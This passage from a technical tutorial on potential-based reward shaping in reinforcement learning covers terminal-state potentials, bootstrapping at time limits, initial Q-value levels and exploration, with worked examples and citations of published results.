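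"Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice" (Harutyunyan et al., 2015) aims to let designers state the extra rewards directly, such as a bonus for moving right or down in a grid. A second table learns a potential from the negatives of these rewards while the main table learns the task, so the potential depends on the action and changes over time. The paper claims that the learner needs to add back only the potential's starting value, so if that value is zero, the learner can act on its Q-values as usual.

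Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this is wrong in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). When the learner chooses an action in s, the future shaping rewards depend on that action's current potential, which is no longer zero by then. Bad advice can therefore leave the learner with a suboptimal policy, a case that the 2015 experiments did not test. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but in their experiments the corrected method no longer learned faster from good advice. They instead proposed biasing action choice directly toward the advice and letting the bias fade to zero.

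### Testing an implementation

The recorded-sequence test from the last section can also show where an error comes from. What matters is where the residual

d(s,a) = Q′(s,a) − Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

first differs from zero by more than rounding error. For Sarsa, the recording must include the next action a′. Since the theorem holds for any potential, the test can use random numbers for Φ and Q₀, apart from a potential of zero in terminal states. These are better than the designer's real potential, which may be zero in so many states that it hides errors. The recording should contain finished episodes, time limits, and the largest and smallest rewards in the task. With several agents, the same test works on each agent's table, because Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that the equivalence carries over.

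A real error is usually far larger than rounding error. Suppose the potentials are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the learning rate is 0.5, and the shaping reward mistakenly uses γ = 1. The first move from s1 to s2 then gives a residual of −0.025, whereas double-precision rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁶ for numbers of this size. The test should stop at the first clear residual, because later updates bootstrap from the faulty entry and spread the error to other states. The table lists likely causes, assuming that both learners use the same code to process rewards.

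| Where the first residual appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Before any update | The starting table is wrong, for example because it contains F instead of Φ, or the potential depends on the action |
| On an ordinary move, in proportion to Φ(s′) | F uses a different γ from the update |
| Only when adding F takes the reward past a limit | The code clips rewards after adding F |
| On every move with a nonzero F, in proportion to F | The code rescales rewards after adding F |
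| On most moves, by a proportion of F that drifts over time | The code normalizes rewards with running statistics |
| Only when an estimated value reaches a limit | The code clips the value of the next state |
| On entering a state whose potential has changed | The potential is not fixed; the residual is −αγ times the change |
| On the last move of an episode | The code mishandles the potential of a terminal state or a time limit, which the next section covers |

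A recorded sequence cannot reveal a faulty action rule, because neither learner chooses its own actions. The test should therefore also compute the probability each learner would give each action in every visited state. If these probabilities differ between the learners while the residuals are zero, the rule is not advantage-based, unless rounding broke a tie between actions. Random starting values make such ties unlikely.

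## Setting the potential where an episode ends

On the chain, the goal G has a potential of zero. Many designers would give it a high potential instead, because it is the best state in the task. That choice is probably the most common reason L and L′ fail to match in real code.

### The last move of an episode

Since the target for a move into a terminal state is just the reward, the two TD errors on the last move are

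δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − Q(s,a)

δ′ = r − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)] = δ − γΦ(s′)

L still receives γΦ(s′) as part of F, but L′ makes no estimate of s′ that could supply the same term.

Suppose the chain's designer uses the potentials 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and gives G a potential of 1. When the learners first enter G from s3, L's TD error is 1 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.1, and the TD error of L′ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for right in s3 rises from 0 to 0.55 in L's table and from 0.8 to 0.9 in the table of L′. The tables now differ by 0.35 for right in s3 but still by 0.8 for left.

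Both learners will still learn to go right, because the chain has only one way to end an episode and L's extra 0.9 makes that ending more attractive. If G's potential were −2, however, entering G would be worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 to L, not counting −Φ(s3), and L would do better to keep moving along the chain forever.

### Grześ's two goals

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the last state's potential can change the optimal policy. Let an episode visit the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, and let U be its discounted return from the task alone. The shaped return is

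U + Σ γⁱ[γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)] = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where the sum runs from i = 0 to N − 1. The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. But the learner's actions influence where the episode ends and how long it takes, so γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best.

In Grześ's example, the learner is in a state with a potential of 0 and chooses between two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the wrong goal has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.101. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

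This does not contradict the 1999 guarantee, which for γ < 1 assumes that the task never ends. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) points out that the last term then vanishes if the potential is bounded. It also notes that a terminal state can be modeled as a state that leads back to itself. The learner would then receive γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N) at every step from step N onward, and the discounted sum of these rewards would be exactly −γᴺΦ(s_N). Code that stops the episode at s_N leaves these rewards out. Setting Φ(s_N) to zero makes them zero, so leaving them out has no effect.

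Grześ earlier proposed setting the whole shaping reward to zero on the last move. He rejects this in the 2017 paper because it only moves the problem back one state. Suppose each of his two goals has a new state before it, and these new states have potentials of 1000 and 10. With no shaping on the last move, the route to the wrong goal is worth 1000γ and the route to the right one is worth 10γ + 100γ = 110γ, so the wrong route is worth more for every γ above zero. If the code instead keeps F on the last move and sets only the goals' potentials to zero, the last moves subtract the 1000 and the 10 again. The routes are then worth 0 and 100γ, as they are without shaping.

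Giving all terminal states the same potential C is safe only without discounting. Without discounting, every episode that ends gains C, but with discounting an episode of N steps gains γᴺC, so shorter episodes gain more. For example, say that going left from s1 on the chain leads into a pit, which ends the episode without a reward, and that the pit and G both have a potential of 10. Leaving out −Φ(s1), which is the same for both routes, the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the pit and 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 8.1 for the goal. L therefore learns to go left into the pit.

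The same problem can arise with several agents. Grześ describes a two-step game in which two agents share a final payoff of 10, −10 or 9, depending on their moves. The original theory of multi-agent shaping and the agents' learning rule both allow a large potential on the state that pays −10. If that potential is above 20 and there is no discounting, the agents do best by going to that state together. Neither gains by deviating, so the shaping has created a Nash equilibrium that the original game did not have.

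In Bahrpeyma's general form of the requirement, the term left over at the end of an episode must not depend on the learner's actions, and a terminal potential of zero is one way to ensure this. Zero is also the only value that makes L match an initialized learner that does not bootstrap from terminal states. Recent work, such as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, treats a terminal potential of zero as a standard condition.

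Setting the terminal potential to zero has a side effect if the other potentials are negative, as they are when a designer uses minus the distance to the goal. Every terminal state, including the bad ones, then has a higher potential than its neighbors. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a grid with a line of lava that ends the episode. With a straight-line potential, stepping into the lava halfway along the path earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, against about 0.12 for the best step toward the goal. The shaping rewards over an episode still sum to −Φ(s₀) whether the agent dies or succeeds, so the lava is never optimal. But early in training, this potential more than doubled the number of deaths. An initialized learner has the same incentive, because its Q-values all start negative and a terminal state is worth zero. The next section discusses how raising all nonterminal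 potentials by a constant changes this incentive.

### Matching learners can both be wrong

There is another way to make L and L′ agree when Φ(G) = 1, and it is a bad one. Some tabular programs have a row for each terminal state and always bootstrap from the next row. This works as long as the terminal rows contain zeros, because no update ever changes them. If the programmer initializes the table by adding Φ to every row, the row for G permanently contains 1, and the TD error of L′ on the last move becomes

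δ′ = r + γΦ(G) − Φ(s) − Q(s,a) = δ

The learners match again, and the residual from the last section is zero for every entry. But both now learn a task in which reaching a terminal state adds γΦ(s′) to the reward. In Grześ's example, both would choose the goal that gives no reward. Starting values in other states could not cause this, because learning would eventually correct them. But the learner never takes an action in a terminal state, so it never corrects that state's Q-values.

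Testing that shaping and initialization are equivalent therefore does not show that either is correct. Müller and Kudenko derive the condition on Φ from the initialized learner. The Q-values of a terminal state must be zero, so the potential that a designer adds to them must be zero too.

### Time limits

Many episodes are truncated, meaning that a time limit ends them while the learner is still in the middle of the task. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between truncation and a real ending with a racing car. If the race really ends after the last lap, it does not matter that the car is about to crash as it crosses the line, but if the finish is only a cut-off in training, the car should drive as though it had to keep going.

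A learner can handle truncation in two ways. It can treat the last state as terminal and use only the reward as its target, or it can bootstrap from the last state as on any other move. Let b be 1 if the learner bootstraps from s′ and 0 if it does not. Let z be 1 if the code includes γΦ(s′) in the shaping reward and 0 if it sets that potential to zero. Writing out the two TD errors as before gives

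δ − δ′ = γ(z − b)Φ(s′)

| Target on the last move | Φ(s′) in the shaping reward | δ − δ′ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Zero | 0 |
| Reward only | Kept | γΦ(s′) |
| Reward plus bootstrap | Kept | 0 |
| Reward plus bootstrap | Zero | −γΦ(s′) |

The code should therefore set the potential to zero exactly when it drops the bootstrap term.

Grześ gives a different rule, which sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including after a fixed number of steps. The same state may keep its potential in episodes that continue past it. Müller and Kudenko use the same rule. It suits the learners Grześ describes, which give the last state a value of zero however the episode ends, but it breaks the match between L and L′ when they bootstrap through the time limit. For such learners, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not break the match, because L's estimate of the last state's value is lower than that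 of L′ by Φ(s_N), and this difference cancels the term when L bootstraps.

Grześ's rule can even change the policy such a learner learns. Suppose the potentials of s1, s2 and s3 are −3, −2 and −1, and a random time limit cuts off one move in 20. If the code sets the potential to zero at each cut-off, a cut-off in s1 gives L an extra 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Again leaving out −Φ(s1), bumping into the left wall forever is then worth 0.05 × 2.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.35. Walking straight to the goal is worth only 0.94, of which 0.81 comes from the task, so L learns to stay at the wall.

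Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential at their time limit of 324 steps, and they list correct bootstrapping there among the conditions for an exact match. They calculate that the leftover term changes an episode's return, measured from the first move, by at most about 4% of the largest potential, because 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04. But if the learner does not bootstrap at the limit, the TD error on the last move is off by 0.99 times the potential, and later updates carry part of this error back to earlier states.

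### When should a learner bootstrap at a time limit?

Whether the learner should bootstrap at a time limit depends on the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. If the limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts a fixed time, the learner should not bootstrap, and its state should include the time remaining. If the limit serves only to vary the training data, the learner should bootstrap.

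They show the difference in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where each move costs 1 and the time limit is three steps. A Q-learner that observes the remaining time heads for the nearest goal it can reach and otherwise stays where it is. A learner that bootstraps at the limit always heads for the goal worth 50, which is right if the limit is artificial. The usual learner, which does neither, heads for the nearest goal even when it is out of reach. Whether it bootstraps from a state depends on the remaining time, which it does not observe, so its Q-values settle on an average of the targets with and without bootstrapping.

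L and L′ can also match and still be wrong in the case of this third learner. With a potential of zero at the time limit, they make identical updates and average the same conflicting targets. The targets no longer conflict if the state includes the remaining time. Running out of time then leads to a true terminal state with a potential of zero, and the potential of other states can depend on the time left. L′ needs a table entry for each combination of position and time.

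Bootstrapping at artificial limits can make a large difference even without shaping. In another grid, Pardo and colleagues trained Q-learners on moves stored in a replay buffer. Learners that treated the limit as terminal did much worse as the buffer grew, while buffer size hardly affected those that bootstrapped. With bootstrapping, a simulated one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements in simulated walking tasks, especially where robots often reached the limit, and noted that researchers often leave this detail undocumented.

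### What current software does

OpenAI's Gym library, for years the standard interface between tasks and learners, made the mistake easy. It returned a single flag, `done`, for both kinds of ending and kept the reason in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor Gymnasium, checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled time limits correctly (*Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*).

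Gym since version 0.26 and all versions of Gymnasium return two flags, terminated and truncated. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* recommends multiplying the bootstrap term by (1 − terminated), where older code often used (1 − done). A time limit that is part of the task counts as termination. The names can still mislead, since Gymnasium's documentation gives a robot leaving its permitted area as an example of truncation. A designer who regards this as a failure should make it a terminal state.

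Whether a shaping wrapper is correct can depend on the learning library, because libraries use the flags differently. Stable-Baselines3 bootstraps at truncation in its implementation of PPO (proximal policy optimization, an actor-critic method). *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm* adds γ times the estimated value of the final observation to the last reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used this library, so they were right to keep the potential at the time limit. A user of the CleanRL library explained in a GitHub discussion that its PPO code did not bootstrap at truncation because the developer wanted to stay faithful to the original algorithm. With that code, the potential must be zero at truncation too.

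Automatic resets can also put the wrong potential into F. Programs that run many copies of a task often restart a copy as soon as its episode ends, and return the first state of the new episode in place of the last state of the old one. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for reinforcement learning, warns that the next stored value then belongs to a different episode and cannot be used for bootstrapping. For the same reason, the potential of the new episode's first state cannot be used in F. Computing F in a wrapper around each copy, before the reset, avoids the error. When a batch of training data ends but the episode continues in the next batch, the potential stays in F because the learner bootstraps at that point.

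### Finding and fixing the error

The residual test from the last section shows where the potential does not match the learner's bootstrapping. If the code keeps a potential where the learner does not bootstrap, the first residual appears on the last move of an episode and equals −αγΦ(s′), which is −0.45 on the chain with Φ(G) = 1 and α = 0.5. If the code sets a potential to zero where the learner does bootstrap, the residual appears only at time limits and equals +αγΦ(s′).

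The programmer can catch the case where both learners are wrong by adding up the discounted shaping rewards of each episode that ends in a terminal state. The sum must equal −Φ(s₀). On the direct route from s1 it should be −0.2, but a potential of 1 at G makes it 0.529. For L′, the programmer should check that terminal rows contain zeros or that the update never reads them.

The error may show up in training curves as a shaped return that rises while the task reward stays flat. The learner may end episodes in states with high potential and little reward, or avoid ending them if terminal potentials are negative. The policy may also change with the length of an artificial time limit, although faulty bootstrapping can cause this without any shaping.

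The fix takes one line:

`F = gamma * (1 - terminated) * phi(next_state) - phi(state)`

The flag must be the same one the learner uses in its target. If the learner also stops bootstrapping at time limits, the line needs (1 − done) instead, and the wrapper that computes F must go outside the one that imposes the limit so that it receives the truncation signal.

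## Setting the level of the potential: optimism and exploration

Adding the same constant to the potential of every nonterminal state keeps the states in the same order but changes how the learner explores. The potential acts as a starting value, so the constant raises or lowers all the starting Q-values. If these are too high, the learner tries every action many times before it settles on a policy, and if they are too low, it may keep repeating the first action it tries.

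### The first update

Suppose all of L's entries start at the same number Q₀. When L takes an action for the first time and moves from s to a nonterminal state s′ that it has not yet updated, its TD error is

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γQ₀ − Q₀

The entry for this action rises above those of the untried actions in s exactly when δ is positive, which means

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

A greedy learner that returns to s repeats the action if that action's entry has risen, and switches to an untried action if it has fallen. If s′ is terminal, L does not bootstrap and Φ(s′) is zero, so the condition for a rise becomes r − Φ(s) > Q₀.

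The table shows the first TD errors on the chain of three states when the potential is exactly V\*.

| First move | Q₀ = 0 | Q₀ = 1 | Q₀ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, right | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| s1, left (stays in s1) | −0.081 | −0.181 | 0.019 |
| s2, right | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| s2, left | −0.171 | −0.271 | −0.071 |
| s3, right, to G | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| s3, left | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.09 |

With Q₀ = 0, the entries for good moves hold and, as before, the learner tries each bad move at most once.

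With Q₀ = 1, the initial values are optimistic (above the optimal values), so trying an action lowers its estimated value and the learner goes on to try the others. The estimate falls most for entering the goal. L′ starts with a value of 2 for this move from s3 but receives only 1, so after its first success it prefers to go left from s3 for a while.

With Q₀ = −1, the start is pessimistic. Staying in s1 now has a positive TD error of 0.019, so a greedy learner that tries it first will do it again. The entry for staying climbs toward −0.81 while the entry for right stays at −1, so only a random exploratory move can get the learner to go right. The table of L′ shows why. Its values in s1 start at −0.19, and bumping into the wall forever is worth 0, which is higher than the initial estimate for going right.

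The best uniform initial Q-value is therefore slightly below zero, where updates raise the values of good moves and lower those of bad moves. On the chain, any Q₀ between −0.81 and 0 has this effect.

Müller and Kudenko ran the same comparison on a 25-by-25 grid, with the goal in the corner opposite the start and V\* as the potential. Learners whose values started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps, even though V\* is the best advice that can be expressed as a potential on states. Learners whose values started at 0 converged fast, but their performance took much longer to stabilize, because the entries for good moves were tied with those for untried ones. A slightly pessimistic start fixed this. The paper gives this starting value as 0.01, presumably with a minus sign missing, because a start of 0.01 would be optimistic and the entries for good moves would fall.

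A wrong level does more harm on a large grid. With γ = 0.95, the value in the paper's later grid experiments, V\* is only about 0.09 at the start corner, which is 48 moves from the goal, and the shaping reward for bumping into the wall there is −0.0045. An initial value of 1 lowers the entry for every ordinary move, good or bad, by 0.05 before scaling. The difference the potential makes is less than a tenth of that.

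### When a low start takes exponential time

The level can matter far more than this. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) showed that a simple change in the rewards or starting values can affect how many moves a learner with no prior knowledge needs to reach a goal for the first time.

Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, compares two ways of representing the same task as rewards for a greedy Q-learner with a learning rate of 1 in a deterministic environment. The goal-reward representation gives a reward of 1 for entering a goal and 0 for every other move, as in the chain. The action-penalty representation gives a reward of −1 for every move. Both make the shortest route optimal, but the goal-reward representation needs discounting.

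With goal rewards and a table of zeros, the table doesn't record which actions the learner has tried, so the learner moves at random until it first reaches a goal. On a chain of 100 states, this takes 10,100 moves on average, which is slow but feasible. If going left leads back to s1 from every state, however, the learner must go right n times in a row on a chain of n states. This takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 random moves on average, which is 14 for three states and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 100.

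The designer can reduce the worst case to the order of n³ moves, where n is the number of states, either by switching to action penalties and keeping the initial Q-values at 0, or by keeping the goal rewards and setting every initial Q-value to 1. In both cases, each action's initial Q-value is at least as high as its optimal value. The learner's first moves now lower the Q-values of the actions it takes, so it turns to actions it has tried less often.

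The n³ comes from a sum much like the one behind shaping. With action penalties and no discounting, a greedy move from s to s′ replaces an entry equal to U(s), the largest entry in s, with U(s′) − 1. When we add these changes along the learner's path, the U terms of the states in between cancel, so the sum of all entries in the table falls by about one per move. A move that leaves the learner in the same state needs a small correction. The sum cannot keep falling, because no entry drops below its optimal value, which is at least −n. If no two actions in a state have the same effect, there are at most n² entries, so the learner must reach a goal within roughly n³ moves. For the chain of 100 states on which left leads back to s1, the same count gives fewer than 15,300 moves.

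Koenig extends the result to discounted goal rewards by taking logarithms. An entry of γᵏ in one table corresponds to −(k + 1) in the other, so both learners rank the actions identically and make the same moves.

No other method that starts without knowledge has a better worst case. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) describes a task in which each state has one action that leads a step closer to the goal and others that lead back to every earlier state. An unlucky learner tries all the backward actions first and needs at least (n³ − n)/6 moves, or 166,650 for 100 states. Building a map does not help here, because a map does not show where an untried action leads. In some other tasks, a learner with a map needs at most on the order of n² moves, while Q-learning can need on the order of n³.

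These proofs cover only the first arrival at a goal in deterministic environments. If outcomes are random, a run of bad luck can push an entry below its optimal value even after an optimistic start, so the argument above no longer holds. Koenig left that case to future work. He also found that tasks in which every move can be reversed, such as mazes and sliding-tile puzzles, are easy even for methods that can take exponential time on other tasks. A test on an ordinary grid may therefore not show how badly a low start can perform.

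Wiewiora used the 1996 results to warn that designers should choose potentials carefully. Since shaping is equivalent to initialization, a potential that leaves the starting values below the optimal ones may lead to exponential learning time.

But a start below the optimal values can still work well. On the chain, the potentials 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are well below V\*, yet they work better with Q₀ = 0 than V\* does. Every first move to the right has a positive TD error and every first move to the left has a negative one, so once a greedy learner has tried moving right from a state, it keeps doing so. In Koenig's bad case, the start is both low and flat, so there are no differences in value to guide the learner.

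### The value of wandering forever

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values* (2006), worked out where the line between too high and too low lies for a uniform start. They consider tasks that pay r∞ for every move except the one into the goal, which pays more. A learner that never finds the goal has a return of

Q∞ = r∞ / (1 − γ)

If every entry starts at Qᵢ, the first update of an ordinary move changes the entry to

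Qᵢ + α(1 − γ)(Q∞ − Qᵢ)

When Qᵢ is above Q∞, states the learner has visited have lower values than new ones, so it explores systematically. When Qᵢ is below Q∞, visited states have higher values and the learner keeps returning to them, which Matignon and colleagues call "moving round in circles". When Qᵢ equals Q∞, the learner wanders at random. Koenig's two representations fit this pattern. With goal rewards, Q∞ is 0, so a table initialized to zeros equals Q∞. With action penalties and γ = 0.9, Q∞ is −10, so the same zeros are far above it.

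Their experiment used a maze of 20 by 20 squares where each move went as intended with probability 0.6. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and Q∞ was 0. Learners with an optimistic start found the goal faster in the first trials than learners that started from 0, but took longer in later trials because they were still exploring. The effect grew with the starting value. The paper reports no results for starts below 0 because those learners took too long to reach the goal.

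The formula shows why optimism wears off slowly. With the experiment's α of 0.1 and γ of 0.9, a first update removes 1% of the gap between Qᵢ and Q∞. At γ = 0.99, it would remove 0.1%.

To avoid this problem, Matignon and colleagues recommend starting the Q-values close to Q∞ and adding a small bump around the goal. In the maze, the bump was a bell-shaped function of the distance to the goal, with a height of 0.001 against a goal reward of 1. Although it ignored the walls, it made learning much faster than a start of zero. On a simulated pendulum that the learner had to swing upright, raising the uniform start from 0 to 0.1 clearly helped, but the bump added little when the reward was 1 near the top and 0 elsewhere.

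The same paper advises against reward shaping because it can trap the learner. Its example is a penalty equal to the squared distance to the goal, which draws the learner into dead ends but is not potential-based. The paper instead recommends adding a bump to the initial Q-values. The bump depends only on the state, so by Wiewiora's theorem it has exactly the same effect as potential-based shaping, which is a form of the method the paper appears to reject.

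### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer can also change the starting level by accident, by adding a constant c to every reward. A constant potential Φ gives a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ on every ordinary move. Setting this equal to c gives

Φ = c / (γ − 1)

The learner with the altered rewards therefore behaves like one with the original rewards and a starting table lower by c/(1 − γ). A constant bonus has the effect of a more pessimistic starting table, and a constant penalty has the effect of a more optimistic one. The shift is large when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward has the same effect as raising every entry in the starting table by 100.

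Terminal states are an exception, because their potential must be zero. On the last move of an episode, the constant potential gives a shaping reward of −Φ = c/(1 − γ), not c. Adding c there instead can change the optimal policy. With c = 1 on the chain, entering the goal from s3 gives a reward of 2, but moving back and forth forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the optimal policy avoids the goal. The matching potential is −10 in s1, s2 and s3 and 0 in G. The last move then gives a reward of 1 + 10 = 11, and entering the goal is optimal again. Müller and Kudenko point out that Sun and colleagues' 2022 work on constant reward shifts leaves out this exception.

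The exception also provides a way to remove the early attraction of lava in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every nonterminal potential lowers the shaping reward by 0.01 on moves between nonterminal states and by 1 on moves into terminal states. Stepping into the lava then earns about −0.5 instead of 0.5, while the best step toward the goal still earns 0.11. The shaping reward for entering the goal also falls by 1, which limits how far a designer can raise the potentials.

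Negative potentials cause problems even without lava. Setting the potential to minus the distance to the goal gives −3, −2 and −1 on the chain. With Q₀ = 0, staying in s1 then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3, and a greedy learner that tries this first will repeat it. In terms of L′, every entry starts below Q∞.

### Matching a potential to the rewards

Müller and Kudenko turn the first-update rule into requirements for a useful potential, building on earlier ones by Grześ and Kudenko that ignored the task rewards and starting values. Take two neighboring states with Φ(s′) > Φ(s). Moving up from s to s′ should raise the learner's entry, and moving down or staying put should not:

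r∞ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

r∞ + γΦ(s) − Φ(s′) < (1 − γ)Q₀

r∞ + γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q₀

A designer who already has a potential can meet these requirements more easily by shifting it. For nonterminal states, Müller and Kudenko define

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b / (γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r∞

The shift adds b to the shaping reward of every ordinary move, which cancels both r∞ and Q₀ in the three requirements. The starting table of L′ becomes

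Q₀ + Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + r∞ / (1 − γ)

which no longer contains Q₀. The formula therefore places the potential on top of Q∞, just as Matignon and colleagues do with their bump, but without touching the Q-values themselves.

Moves that end an episode need separate requirements. Entering the goal, which pays r_g, should raise the entry, and any other ending should lower it:

r_g − Φ(s) > Q₀

r∞ − Φ(s) < Q₀

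(The paper has (1 − γ)Q₀ on the right of both lines, which would be correct only if the learner bootstrapped from terminal states.) The range of the potentials therefore cannot exceed r_g − r∞. If the goal pays 1 and other moves pay 0, the highest and lowest potentials can differ by at most 1. A larger difference would make the learner avoid the goal at first, so scaling up the potential cannot correct a wrong level.

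If every move gives the same reward, including the move into the goal, no potential meets both requirements in a state that has both kinds of ending. Shifting the potential does not help. It changes the condition for a rise to r − Φ(s) > r∞/(1 − γ), where r is the reward for the last move. If every move gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.95, the right-hand side is −20, and any ending looks attractive. If the reward is 1 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 100, and any ending looks bad.

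### Small steps toward the goal

Even at the right level, a potential can reward a small step in the wrong way. With Q₀ and r∞ at zero and positive potentials, an improvement of size d earns a negative shaping reward if

d < Φ(s) × (1 − γ) / γ

Suppose the potential on the 25-by-25 grid rises by 1/48 per step, from 0 at the start to nearly 1 beside the goal. For γ = 0.95, the factor (1 − γ)/γ is 1/19, so the shaping reward for a correct step is positive for the first 19 steps, zero for the 20th and negative after that. The shaping reward is therefore more likely to have the wrong sign where the potential is high. Müller and Kudenko state the reverse, although their formula for positive potentials is correct.

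Negative potentials have the opposite fault of giving a positive reward for small steps in the wrong direction. This is more harmful because a greedy learner repeats a bad move if its Q-value has risen. If a good move's Q-value has fallen, the learner just tries the alternatives, whose values usually fall further.

If the potential varies continuously, some steps will always be too small. On a grid, where steps have a minimum size, an exponential potential solves the problem. Müller and Kudenko replace Φ(s) with a base raised to the power Φ(s), so each step toward the goal multiplies the potential by a fixed factor. If this factor is greater than 1/γ, the shaping reward for a correct step is positive everywhere. With a base of 32 and steps of 1/48, the factor is about 1.075, and 1/γ is 1.053. V\* grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, which is why good moves earned exactly zero in the first table.

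### Tests on a grid

Müller and Kudenko tested the bias formula with tabular Q-learners on a square grid, using α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.95. The potential was an exponential function, with base 32, of the true number of moves to the goal. They trained learners for 250,000 steps from starting Q-values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value they tried three values of b, with five runs per setting. Episodes stopped after 250 steps.

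In the first version of the task, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and all other moves gave 0. For the three starting values, the formula gives a b of −0.05, 0 or 0.05. Only learners with the matching b found the optimal route, and they found it quickly. The others did not improve during training. At this discount factor, an error of only 0.05 in b shifts every value in the starting table by 1, which is as large as the reward for reaching the goal.

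In the second version, every move gave a reward of −1, so the matching b was 0.95, 1 or 1.05. Again only the matching b sped up learning, but some of the five runs converged very quickly and others never converged. In the failed runs, the agent kept returning to a place where the time limit had once stopped an episode.

The shift causes this directly. With Q₀ = 0 and b = 1, it lowers every nonterminal potential by 20. Since Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at the time limit, being cut off earned a shaping reward of nearly 20, and the learner sought that reward again. They suggest longer episodes, which would make the learner more likely to find the goal before being cut off. The last section's rule for artificial time limits removes the cause, because being cut off then earns nothing extra and the goal is the only ending with a large bonus.

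Some learners with the wrong b also began to improve late in training on this version. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to the penalty of 1 per move, which acts like optimistic initial Q-values.

### Tests with a deep Q-network

The same paper tested the formula on two standard control tasks with a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network in place of the table. The experiments used γ = 0.99 and the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, with ten training runs per configuration. The untrained networks' Q-values were between about −1 and 1. Correcting for these would change b by at most 0.01, so the experiments corrected only for the rewards.

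In Cart Pole, the learner moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns 1 per step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to vertical, and did not depend on the cart's position. The formula gives a b of about −1. With a b of zero or below, learning was reliably faster than without shaping and led to a better policy. With a b above zero, episodes ended almost at once. For example, a b of 1 lowers all nonterminal potentials by 100, so dropping the pole earns a shaping reward of about 100.

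In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the time limit is 200 steps. The potential was the car's speed, which is imperfect advice because the car has to slow down whenever it changes direction. Only b = 0 and b = 1 led to policies that solved the task reliably, and b = 1, the value from the formula, gave the best ones. The runs varied little, and no learners appeared to get stuck as some had on the grid. Müller and Kudenko do not explain why.

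Mountain Car supports the formula better than Cart Pole, where the exact value hardly mattered as long as it was not positive. Unlike an update to a table, an update to a network can change the Q-values of states the learner has never visited. By the time the learner reaches those states, their values may no longer be the ones for which the designer chose b.

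## How much learning time a potential can save

A potential only sets where a tabular learner starts, so even a perfect guess can save only so much. Suppose the designer knows the optimal values and sets Φ = V\*. The expected shaped reward for taking action a in s is then

E[r + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)

This is zero for the best action and negative for all others. In a deterministic task, as on the three-state chain, trying each bad action once is therefore enough to rule it out, and the goal reward doesn't first have to propagate back through the table.

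But the learner still has to make those tries. On a chain of 100 states, a greedy learner with Φ = V\* and Q₀ = 0 goes left at most once from each state, so it reaches the goal within 299 moves, while random moves take 10,100 on average. If going left leads back to s1 from every state, each mistake takes more moves to undo, and the limit rises to 5,150. Without shaping, a learner that starts with all Q-values at zero takes exponential time on this second chain, but one that starts with uniformly optimistic values is guaranteed to reach the goal in fewer than 15,300 moves. Most of the saving in this task therefore comes from not starting at zero, and knowing V\* perfectly improves the guarantee only about threefold over a single well-chosen constant.

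If outcomes are random, the learner has to try each action repeatedly to average out the noise. It also still bootstraps with the full discount factor, so errors in one state's values affect the states before it. With Φ = V\*, it could skip bootstrapping and compare actions by their average immediate shaped reward, but it can't tell this from the shaped rewards.

### Shortening the horizon

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from this that shaping alone need not speed up learning. Their remedy, HuRL, also lowers the discount factor and uses the potential to replace the distant rewards that the learner then ignores. For a number λ between 0 and 1, the learner uses

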